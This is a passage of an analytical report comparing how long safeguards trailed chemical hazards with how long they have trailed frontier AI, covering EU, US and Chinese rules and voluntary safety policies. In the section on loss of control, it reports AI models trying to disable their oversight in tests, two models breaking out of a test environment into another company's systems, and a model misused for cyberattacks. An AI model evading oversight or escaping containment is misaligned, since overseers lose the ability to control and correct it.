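Hocherman and colleagues also report a 60-year lag for PFAS between the first evidence of harm and drinking water guidelines. But they date that evidence to the late 1960s and early 1970s, which would make the lag shorter than 60 years. The figure fits better when counted from DuPont's finding in about 1961. The United States set its first binding national limits on PFAS in drinking water in April 2024, about 63 years after that finding.

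Exposure also continues after sales stop, particularly when a chemical breaks down slowly. In Japan, the PCB content of breast milk peaked in 1974 and had fallen to about 13% of that peak by 1998, according to UN DESA. Ozone over Antarctica should return to its pre-1980 level between about 2060 and 2075.

Mercury persists even longer. Hocherman and colleagues cite models in which 60% of the mercury now settling from the air is old pollution that soils and oceans have released again. In those models, every five-year delay in cutting emissions makes the eventual policy 14% less effective. Measuring the lag only up to the last sale therefore understates how long people and wildlife are exposed.

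### Time inside the regulatory process

Part of the delay comes after an authority has started work. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental campaign groups, studied 1,109 dossiers under EU chemicals law for *The Need for Speed* (2022). It found that companies can bring a chemical to market in about three weeks, while the authorities take about a decade to bring a harmful one under control.

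The three weeks are for checking that a registration file is complete, whereas the decade includes requests for new tests, scientific opinions and negotiations between governments. The Bureau campaigns for faster bans and so has an interest in a stark contrast, but its ten-year figure is close to what official auditors found in the United States.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rules that the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued between 1981 and 2010 in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012). The rules took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Some covered physical dangers such as machinery, so the average for chemicals alone may differ.

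Today's procedures usually take seven to ten years, which is between a third and a half of the 21-year median from warning to first rule. Even a government that started them on the day of the warning would leave people exposed for most of a decade.

A proposed EU restriction on PFAS shows how long the last stages can take. In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting PFAS as a group, which includes more than 10,000 substances. Companies and others sent in more than 5,600 comments, and the five countries published a revised proposal in August 2025. The European Chemicals Agency planned for its two scientific committees to finish their opinions by the end of 2026. The European Commission must then draft the rule, and the member states must vote on it. Meanwhile, the EU has restricted some PFAS separately, including those in firefighting foam in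 October 2025.

In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of the ban two years later. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to replace it. Industry groups challenged the rule in court. The EPA said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan in July. If the longest deadline holds, American use will end in 2036, 138 years after the first warning the EEA lists.

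### What the sample leaves out

Eight of the nine chemicals, all except PFAS, appear in the European Environment Agency's two volumes. The agency says that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but no preventive action followed. Its editors and advisers chose the topics rather than drawing them at random from all the chemicals that had attracted a warning. A chemical that its maker dropped after a bad laboratory result, or that a regulator stopped before sale, would be unlikely to be included. The medians are therefore probably longer than they would be for hazardous chemicals in general.

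A second gap in the sample works in the opposite direction. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci note that people usually notice damage to wildlife only when it is severe, widespread and affects a conspicuous species. Dead vultures and salmon attract attention, but a little-known insect could vanish unrecorded. Researchers have proved harm for only a few of the world's roughly 350,000 registered chemicals, and the two scientists reject the inference that nearly all of them must be harmless. The chemicals with the longest lags, those whose damage nobody has recognised, have no warning date and so cannot appear in the table.

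Their review also shows that even a short lag can be too long. Farmers in South Asia gave cattle the painkiller diclofenac, and vultures that fed on the carcasses died of kidney failure within days. Governments acted fairly quickly once scientists had found the cause, and India banned veterinary use in 2006. Diclofenac would therefore count as one of the successes in the table, but the vulture populations had already fallen by more than 95% by early 2002.

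Chemicals still in use cause a different problem, which statisticians call censoring. Five of the nine chemicals have an end-of-use date, and their median lag from warning to end of use is 38 years. The other four are still in use, so their lags are still growing, and leaving them out removes mostly long lags. With all nine included, the median is the fifth-longest lag, which is either vinyl chloride's or a longer one, so it is at least 56 years.

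That larger figure is open to an objection too. Governments have not tried to abolish benzene or vinyl chloride and have instead limited how much of them workers and the public take in. Without those two, the median of the remaining seven is 42 years. (Asbestos counts here as finished because the table uses the French ban.)

Hindsight affects the choice of starting date for the lag. In 1937 the American researcher Cecil Drinker presented evidence of harm from PCBs and related compounds at a meeting attended by Monsanto, General Electric and the US Public Health Service. UN DESA notes that the published results did not reach policymakers more widely. In 1969 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported remarkably high levels of PCBs in Baltic Sea wildlife. Sweden restricted PCBs in 1972, 35 years after Drinker's presentation and three years after Jensen's report.

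Drinker's paper is easy to pick out in hindsight, but an official in 1937 would have seen it among many other warnings, without knowing which would prove right. How harshly one judges the 35 years depends on how many of those other warnings were wrong.

### How often early warnings are wrong

The EEA's second volume devoted a chapter to false alarms, after the first had included none. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions, most of them taken from a handful of books and articles by such critics. The chapter built on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

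Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, an authority must have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. A decision to study the matter did not count. Second, later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from the UN's climate panel, which uses it to mean a confidence of 67% to 95%. They looked for evidence first from international scientific bodies, then from national ones, and used individual journal articles only if neither had reviewed the question.

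| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No authority ever regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include DDT, PCBs, mercury in fish and the destruction of the ozone layer, so critics had listed several of the best-established hazards in the tables above as needless scares. Teflon, a PFAS product, is among the undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

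The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the main published objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but called the criteria questionable because, in his view, they labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". At least one entry supports him, since Hansen and Tickner's chapter lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators class it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

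Their definition also makes it very hard to show that an alarm was false. Proving that something is harmless takes more evidence than raising a doubt about it. According to the chapter, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. Once a government has banned a chemical, scientists have little reason to keep testing it, so a mistaken ban may remain an undecided case permanently.

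Because those 32 cases are undecided, the share of false alarms is very uncertain. The undecided cases, real risks and genuine false alarms total 64. If governments restricted all 64, which is a generous assumption, false alarms would make up 6% of them if every undecided risk proved real and 56% if none did. Even a precise share would describe only this collection, since its 88 cases are alleged mistakes that critics chose to publicise.

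The four genuine false alarms are also poor guides to chemical regulation, because only one involved restricting a chemical. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return as severely as the year before. In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In the third case, American regulators were slow to approve the irradiation of food. The fourth case was the restriction on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, which took the form of a warning label.

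The swine flu vaccination programme did far more damage than the saccharin label. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials halted the programme over a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December 1976, officials had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The programme cost more than $100 million, and compensation came to another $83 million. Hansen and Tickner suggest that the saccharin label even encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

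They also argue that a mistaken restriction tends to do less lasting harm than a missed hazard, because governments can quickly discover and reverse it. The swine flu programme, which ended within a year, fits that claim, but the saccharin label does not. Congress required the label in 1977 after studies found bladder cancer in rats, and removed the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. Correcting that false alarm took 23 years, slightly longer than the median time governments took to act on the nine warnings that proved right.

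## How far safeguards have trailed frontier AI deployment

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the release. The nine chemicals had a median lag of 46 years from first sale, so in calendar time the law has come far sooner for frontier AI. The United States still has no federal safety law for frontier developers.

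### The dates so far

| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim rules on generative AI take effect | 15 August 2023 | 9 |
| Anthropic adopts a voluntary safety framework | 19 September 2023 | 10 |
| US president orders developers to report safety tests | 30 October 2023 | 11 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| EU bans on certain AI practices apply | 2 February 2025 | 26 |
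| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| EU gains power to enforce the general-purpose duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 49 |
| EU deadline for models already on sale in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 56 |
| US federal safety law for frontier developers | none by early December 2026 | 48+ |

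November 2022 is a better date for measuring exposure than the release of GPT-3 or GPT-4, because few members of the public had used such a model before ChatGPT came out that month. Counting from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 would shorten every lag by three and a half months, and counting from June 2020, when OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, would lengthen every lag by about 30 months.

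The Chinese rules were the first binding ones by the test applied to the chemicals. But they cover services offered to the public in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, and they mostly govern what those services may generate. So the European dates matter more for models used worldwide.

The EU also had a head start, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. A government that began drafting in December 2022 would probably have taken longer.

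The EU AI Act placed no immediate duties on developers when it entered into force in August 2024. It applies in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out, and the duties for general-purpose models take effect a year before they can be enforced. Many models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 will have left it before they have to comply, because the deadline for such models is August 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

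The EU has already amended the act once. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Sarah Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and toys now apply from August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review. The delay therefore lengthens the lag for many ordinary uses of AI but not for frontier developers.

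California moved quickly once it had a bill that its governor would accept. Legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Most of its provisions took effect in January 2026. The law is a pared-back successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 amid industry opposition, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). But in October 2025 Newsom also delayed the state's AI Transparency Act, which had been due to take effect in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

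New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Measuring the lag only up to the December 2025 signing therefore leaves out about a year in which the rule bound no one.

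President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the US federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. Like the order, the local bans on leaded petrol in 1924 came early and did not last.

Trump then turned to the state laws. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and several bills would do so:

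- A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would override state laws too, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

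Neither had become law by early December. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might fail to introduce a bill before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. After the elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard was possible but did not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. If Congress overrides those laws with something weaker, the American dates in the table will have to change.

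### A voluntary promise that lasted 29 months

Voluntary frameworks came sooner than most of the laws. Seven American companies made general safety promises to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic went further that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked particular safeguards to particular capability levels. The company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

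The policy did lead to at least one technical safeguard. In May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy and about two months before the EU's duties applied, Anthropic switched on filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop the filters, which is plausible, although a company reviewing its own policy has an interest in finding that it worked.

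On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. One of its executives told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its own explanation, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.
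- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could probably not meet the strictest requirements by itself.

The difficulty of testing AI models for risk is itself a form of regulatory lag. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a physical laboratory, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Toxicologists studying benzene did not have this problem because the chemical does not change.

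The new policy replaced the pause with risk reports published every three to six months and public goals, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding". The policy requires outside experts to review the reports in certain circumstances. After questions from readers, Anthropic added a clarification in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though any company can do that without a policy.

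The commitment to pause lasted 29 months. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so that part of the voluntary approach has become law, but the commitment to pause has not. A timeline that dates AI safeguards from September 2023 therefore needs to show which of them were still in place in 2026.

### The lag for three kinds of harm

AI can cause very different kinds of harm, and a rule against one may do nothing about another. The next table uses the EU as a single territory and measures each delay from an early piece of public evidence.

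| Harm | Status in late 2026 | Early public evidence | EU rule applies | Months to rule | Months to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable users | Has occurred | March 2023 | February 2025 | 22 | 40 |
| Help with cyberattacks | Has occurred | January 2023 | August 2025 | 31 | 43 |
| Loss of control | Brief escapes have occurred; lasting loss is a forecast | December 2024 | August 2025 | 8 | 20 |

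**Harm to vulnerable users.** In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on a small open-weight model rather than a frontier one, but families have since sued developers of leading chatbots over similar deaths. It is hard to prove how much a chatbot contributed to any one death. The evidence that some users have been harmed is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many.

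The EU bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The Commission proposed that ban in 2021, before millions of people were confiding in chatbots, and it is poorly suited to the harms that can result. For example, a chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal teenager may not be exploiting the teenager's age in the sense the law requires. A New York law in force since November 2025 addresses the problem more directly by requiring operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. A similar law in California followed in January 2026. China had already required providers in August 2023 to take steps to prevent children from becoming addicted.

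The fastest response concerned sexual images. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images, some possibly of children, appeared on the platform in connection with its AI tool Grok. It used the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate such material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The gap between investigation and ban was less than a year, shorter than for any of the nine chemicals. The images were visible and obviously harmful, and hardly anyone would defend the product, which was not true of any of the chemicals.

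**Help with cyberattacks.** The security company Check Point reported in January 2023 that criminals were using ChatGPT to write malicious software, though the first examples were crude. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

The EU's duties for the most advanced models explicitly cover "cyber offence" (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). SB 53 covers much less, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A criminal who uses a model to steal a hospital's records breaks hacking laws, but the theft would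 rarely reach SB 53's threshold for the developer.

**Loss of control.** The table starts from December 2024, when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that several leading models had sometimes tried to switch off their oversight in tests. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines escaping human control in the journal *Science* in 1960, and counting from his article would give a lag of 65 years, nearly as long as benzene's. But an early warning needs evidence about a product, and Wiener's argument was about machines that did not yet exist.

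For this harm, the rule came before the first documented real case. In July 2026, almost a year after the EU's duties began to apply, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of its kind. Measured from that incident, the lag is about minus 12 months. A lasting loss of control over an AI system remains a forecast, and researchers disagree sharply about how likely it is.

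Although the lag was negative, the rule did not prevent the break-in, which happened when the duties were in force but days before the Commission could enforce them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

It is unclear whether the rule applied. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the agents in these incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about models that escape during testing. If the act doesn't cover such cases, the lag for this form of loss of control has not ended.

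Enforcement has at least begun. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, access models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about intrusions by their models, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

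The office may not have enough staff to follow up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. National authorities, which enforce other parts of the act, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, Gao reports. Compliance can also fall far short of legal duties. Under EU chemicals law, inspectors found failures in 69% of the registration files they checked.

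### Whether calendar years are the right unit

A year of delay matters more when use of a product is growing quickly. If exposure doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a lag of *L* years. If use of a chemical doubles every ten years and the first rule takes 30 years, exposure doubles three times and is 8 times as high when the rule arrives. If use of an AI model doubles every six months and the first rule takes three years, one-tenth as long, exposure doubles six times and is 64 times as high.

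Those rates are assumptions, but AI has measured ones. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 700 million in early August 2025, the week the EU's duties began to apply. The number grew sevenfold in 21 months, doubling about every seven and a half months. Growth then slowed, with weekly users rising from 800 million in October 2025 to 900 million in February 2026.

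The evaluation organisation METR measured AI capability by the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the tasks take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table applies these rates to the two main European lags.

| What was measured | Doubling time | Growth over 32 months | Growth over 44 months |
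|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, November 2023 to August 2025 | 7.5 months | 19 times | 58 times |
| ChatGPT users, October 2025 to February 2026 | 28 months | 2 times | 3 times |
| Task length, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 24 times | 78 times |

The result depends heavily on the period chosen. The wait for enforcement looks almost as serious as the 64-fold illustration at the first rate, but mild at the second. Neither rate held for the whole period, and the second is calculated from two rounded figures less than five months apart. User numbers also understate the growth, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who runs software agents all day.

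The capability figure needs even more careful interpretation, because a model that can complete tasks 24 times as long is not 24 times as dangerous. The ability to complete longer tasks plausibly matters a great deal for cyberattacks, since a break-in takes many steps. But the risk to a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot probably depends more on the hours spent talking than on how much software the model can write.

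If use of the chemicals doubled every ten years, it grew 24-fold over their median lag of 46 years. AI task length grew by the same factor in the 32 months before the EU's duties applied. The match depends on the assumed doubling rate, and actual chemical use did not grow so evenly. Leaded petrol, for example, had about 90% of the American market by the mid-1930s and little share left to gain. Still, the comparison shows how a lag of less than three years can allow as much growth as one of several decades.

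The formula also compares only the start and end of the lag. Harms that build up depend on the total exposure in between, which is (*d*/ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*d*) − 1) in years of exposure at the starting level. This total is about 101 years for the chemical in the illustration and about 45 for the AI model. The chemical is worse by this measure because people were exposed to it for ten times as long. Total exposure is therefore the better guide to how much harm has already accumulated, though the 64-fold figure better shows how large the problem is when a rule arrives.

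Harm per use may also fall. If it halves every year, it drops to an eighth over a three-year lag, and the 64-fold rise in exposure produces only an 8-fold rise in harm. Better filters and training reduce harm per use, but growing capability increases it for misuse such as hacking. None of the three harms has been tracked over time in a way comparable to the user counts, so it is uncertain whether harm per use is rising or falling.

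Recall can also cut exposure abruptly, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, and the Commission can order a withdrawal. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

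Developers cannot recall copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. If exposure had grown 64-fold and a tenth of all use took place on such copies, withdrawing every hosted model would still leave exposure at more than six times its starting level. Exposure to an old open-weight model falls only when people stop using it, because its parameters do not decay, whereas even persistent chemicals such as PCBs slowly break down or disperse.

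## Scientific agreement

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans ten years before scientists traced damage in the ozone layer to them, and governments signed a worldwide treaty six months before that finding. On acid rain, the United States paid for a ten-year research programme and passed a law only when it ended. Agreement among scientists seems to have helped bring about the stronger rules on CFCs, but governments adopted the first rules when scientists agreed much less.

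### CFCs: rules before proof

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, though nobody had yet observed any loss. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which is why companies thought them safe for household sprays. For the same reason they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

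Congress held hearings before the end of the year. A federal task force called the releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that agencies start drafting rules (Roger Pielke, *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*). Officials began with "nonessential" uses, mainly spray cans, for which other propellants were already available.

The percentages in the table below are the US National Academy of Sciences' estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed level.

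| Date | Evidence | Rule or treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland's prediction | – |
| 1976 | Estimated loss: about 7% | – |
| 1978 | – | US ban on most CFC spray cans |
| 1979 | Estimated loss: about 16% | – |
| 1982 | Estimated loss: 5–9% | – |
| 1984 | Estimated loss: 2–4% | – |
| March 1985 | – | Vienna Convention, a framework without limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | – |
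| September 1987 | – | Montreal Protocol, halving CFC use by 1999 |
| March 1988 | Scientists attribute the hole to CFCs | – |
| June 1990 | – | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

Pielke uses this record to dispute the common account that scientists become certain, the public demands action and governments then respond. Estimates of the threat were falling while diplomats prepared the Vienna Convention. Public pressure was also modest. In a poll taken just after the Montreal Protocol, Americans ranked ozone loss 14th among 28 environmental problems.

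Pielke goes too far, though, in concluding that scientific uncertainty is "never an obstacle to action". The disputed prediction was enough to change spray cans, but it did not lead to limits on refrigerators. In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting all CFC production. Some members of Congress used the lower 1982 estimate to argue against regulation, and the agency did not pursue its proposal. By the mid-1980s, growth in uses other than spray cans had brought world production back to roughly its 1974 level.

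In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives scientists a larger role. Governments had found it easy to dismiss one another's national reports, and British officials were more sceptical than American ones. In 1986 about 150 scientists from several countries published a joint assessment, coordinated by NASA and sponsored by the UN's weather and environment agencies, among others. It showed that steady growth in CFC emissions would eventually cause large ozone losses, though losses at constant emissions looked small. According to Parson, it then became much harder for any delegation to claim that science supported doing nothing.

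The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because the negotiators relied on agreement about a narrow point. They did not need to know what had caused the ozone hole, which they deliberately left out of their calculations. No model had predicted that spring ozone over Antarctica would fall by a third or more, and some scientists suspected that unusual winds were responsible. Research flights in August and September 1987 found that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were most concentrated. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, attributed the hole to CFCs.

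Attribution therefore cannot explain the treaty, but it may well explain why governments went from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to abolish them within three years. The treaty also made it easier to tighten the limits, because it required governments to review them against new scientific evidence at least every four years from 1990. The availability of substitutes also mattered.

### Acid rain and manufactured doubt

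In 1963 researchers at Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire, collected rain that was far more acidic than normal. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations was turning into sulphuric acid in the air and falling hundreds of miles away, where it killed fish. The United States passed its main law on the problem in 1990. Hocherman and colleagues cite the ecologist Gene Likens, one of the discoverers, for this 27-year lag. The lag is 18 years if counted from the first American publication in 1972, still longer than the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol.

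Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980, which spent about half a billion dollars over the decade. Likens criticises it for studying the problem while a solution was delayed. Meanwhile, a National Academy committee called for large emission cuts in 1981, and a panel of scientists appointed by the White House recommended starting cuts before the science was complete.

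The research was arguably worth doing, because cutting sulphur was expensive and the programme's surveys found fewer acidified lakes than many people had feared. But Congress passed the law before the programme published its final assessment, so officials were evidently not waiting for the result.

European governments had access to much the same science and acted sooner. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, but Britain and the United States did not. Both burned a great deal of coal, and the wind carried much of their pollution to Scandinavia and Canada. Differences in who would pay for the cuts and who would benefit explain these decisions better than scientific agreement does.

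Officials can cause such delays without industry involvement. Hocherman and colleagues describe a case of illegal waste dumping in southern Italy. Decision-makers responded to early signs of illness by commissioning more epidemiological studies, and a decade passed before the evidence linking the dumping to the illness was convincing.

Companies can also prolong uncertainty on purpose, a practice known as manufactured doubt. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." A company or trade association can do this without false data by paying for research into other possible causes, publicising the few scientists who dissent, and treating each remaining gap as a reason for further study. Since every study has gaps, this can go on indefinitely.

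The same tactics recur in other industries. In research that Hocherman and colleagues review, chemical companies mostly attacked the causal link, even when scientists had good evidence for it. ExxonMobil publicly questioned global warming in ways that contradicted what it knew internally. Other campaigns accused climate scientists of bias or dishonesty. Once warming became hard to deny, opponents increasingly criticised the proposed remedies instead.

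CFC makers required very strong proof of harm before they would act. In the mid-1970s DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It kept the promise in March 1988, within two weeks of the Ozone Trends Panel's announcement. If governments had adopted DuPont's standard, they would not have restricted CFCs in spray cans until 14 years after the first warning.

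### How much proof a rule needs

The European Environment Agency separates three states of knowledge that people often lump together as "uncertainty":

- **Risk.** Scientists know the possible harm and its probability. The agency puts asbestos in this class from 1965.
- **Uncertainty.** They know the possible harm but not its probability. An example is antibiotics in animal feed, which may make bacteria resistant to human medicines.
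- **Ignorance.** They do not know what the harm might be, as with CFCs and ozone before 1974.

More research on a suspected harm can turn uncertainty into risk, but it helps much less with ignorance, because nobody knows what to look for. For ignorance, the agency recommends broad long-term monitoring and treating properties such as persistence as warning signs in themselves.

The agency also argues that the required level of proof should depend on the size of the possible harm, the product's benefits, the alternatives, and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. The level can range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

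A simple formula shows how. Let *C* be the loss from restricting a product that turns out to be harmless, and *D* the net loss from failing to restrict one that turns out to be harmful. If *p* is the probability that the product is harmful, restricting it has the lower expected loss when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. It falls to about 9% if the loss from missing a real hazard is ten times the loss from a false alarm, and rises to about 91% if the reverse is true. The spray-can ban fits this reasoning well. Other propellants were cheap, so the loss from a false alarm, *C*, was small, and a disputed prediction could justify the rule.

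The formula works best for risk. Nobody has a reliable value for *p* under uncertainty, and nobody can estimate *D* under ignorance. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Delay is more attractive when good evidence will arrive soon and any damage is reversible, and much less so when the damage is permanent. Economists have methods for valuing that option, but Hocherman and colleagues report a warning that opponents of a policy can sway the result by exaggerating what might go wrong.

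In the Red Book's terms, choosing the threshold is part of risk management rather than risk assessment. The European Environment Agency calls this choice "a key political decision".

Frontier AI's help with cyberattacks falls between risk and uncertainty, because it has already happened but nobody knows how much worse it will get. Lasting loss of control is a case of uncertainty. Confiding in a chatbot from childhood may have effects that nobody has thought of, which would make it more like CFCs before 1974.

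### What AI researchers agree on

Two international groups now assess the science of AI. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

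The UN General Assembly created the other group in 2025. Its 40 members published their first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, and it often cites the Safety Report, so the two assessments are not independent. The panel describes its findings as a broad consensus, which does not commit any member to every point.

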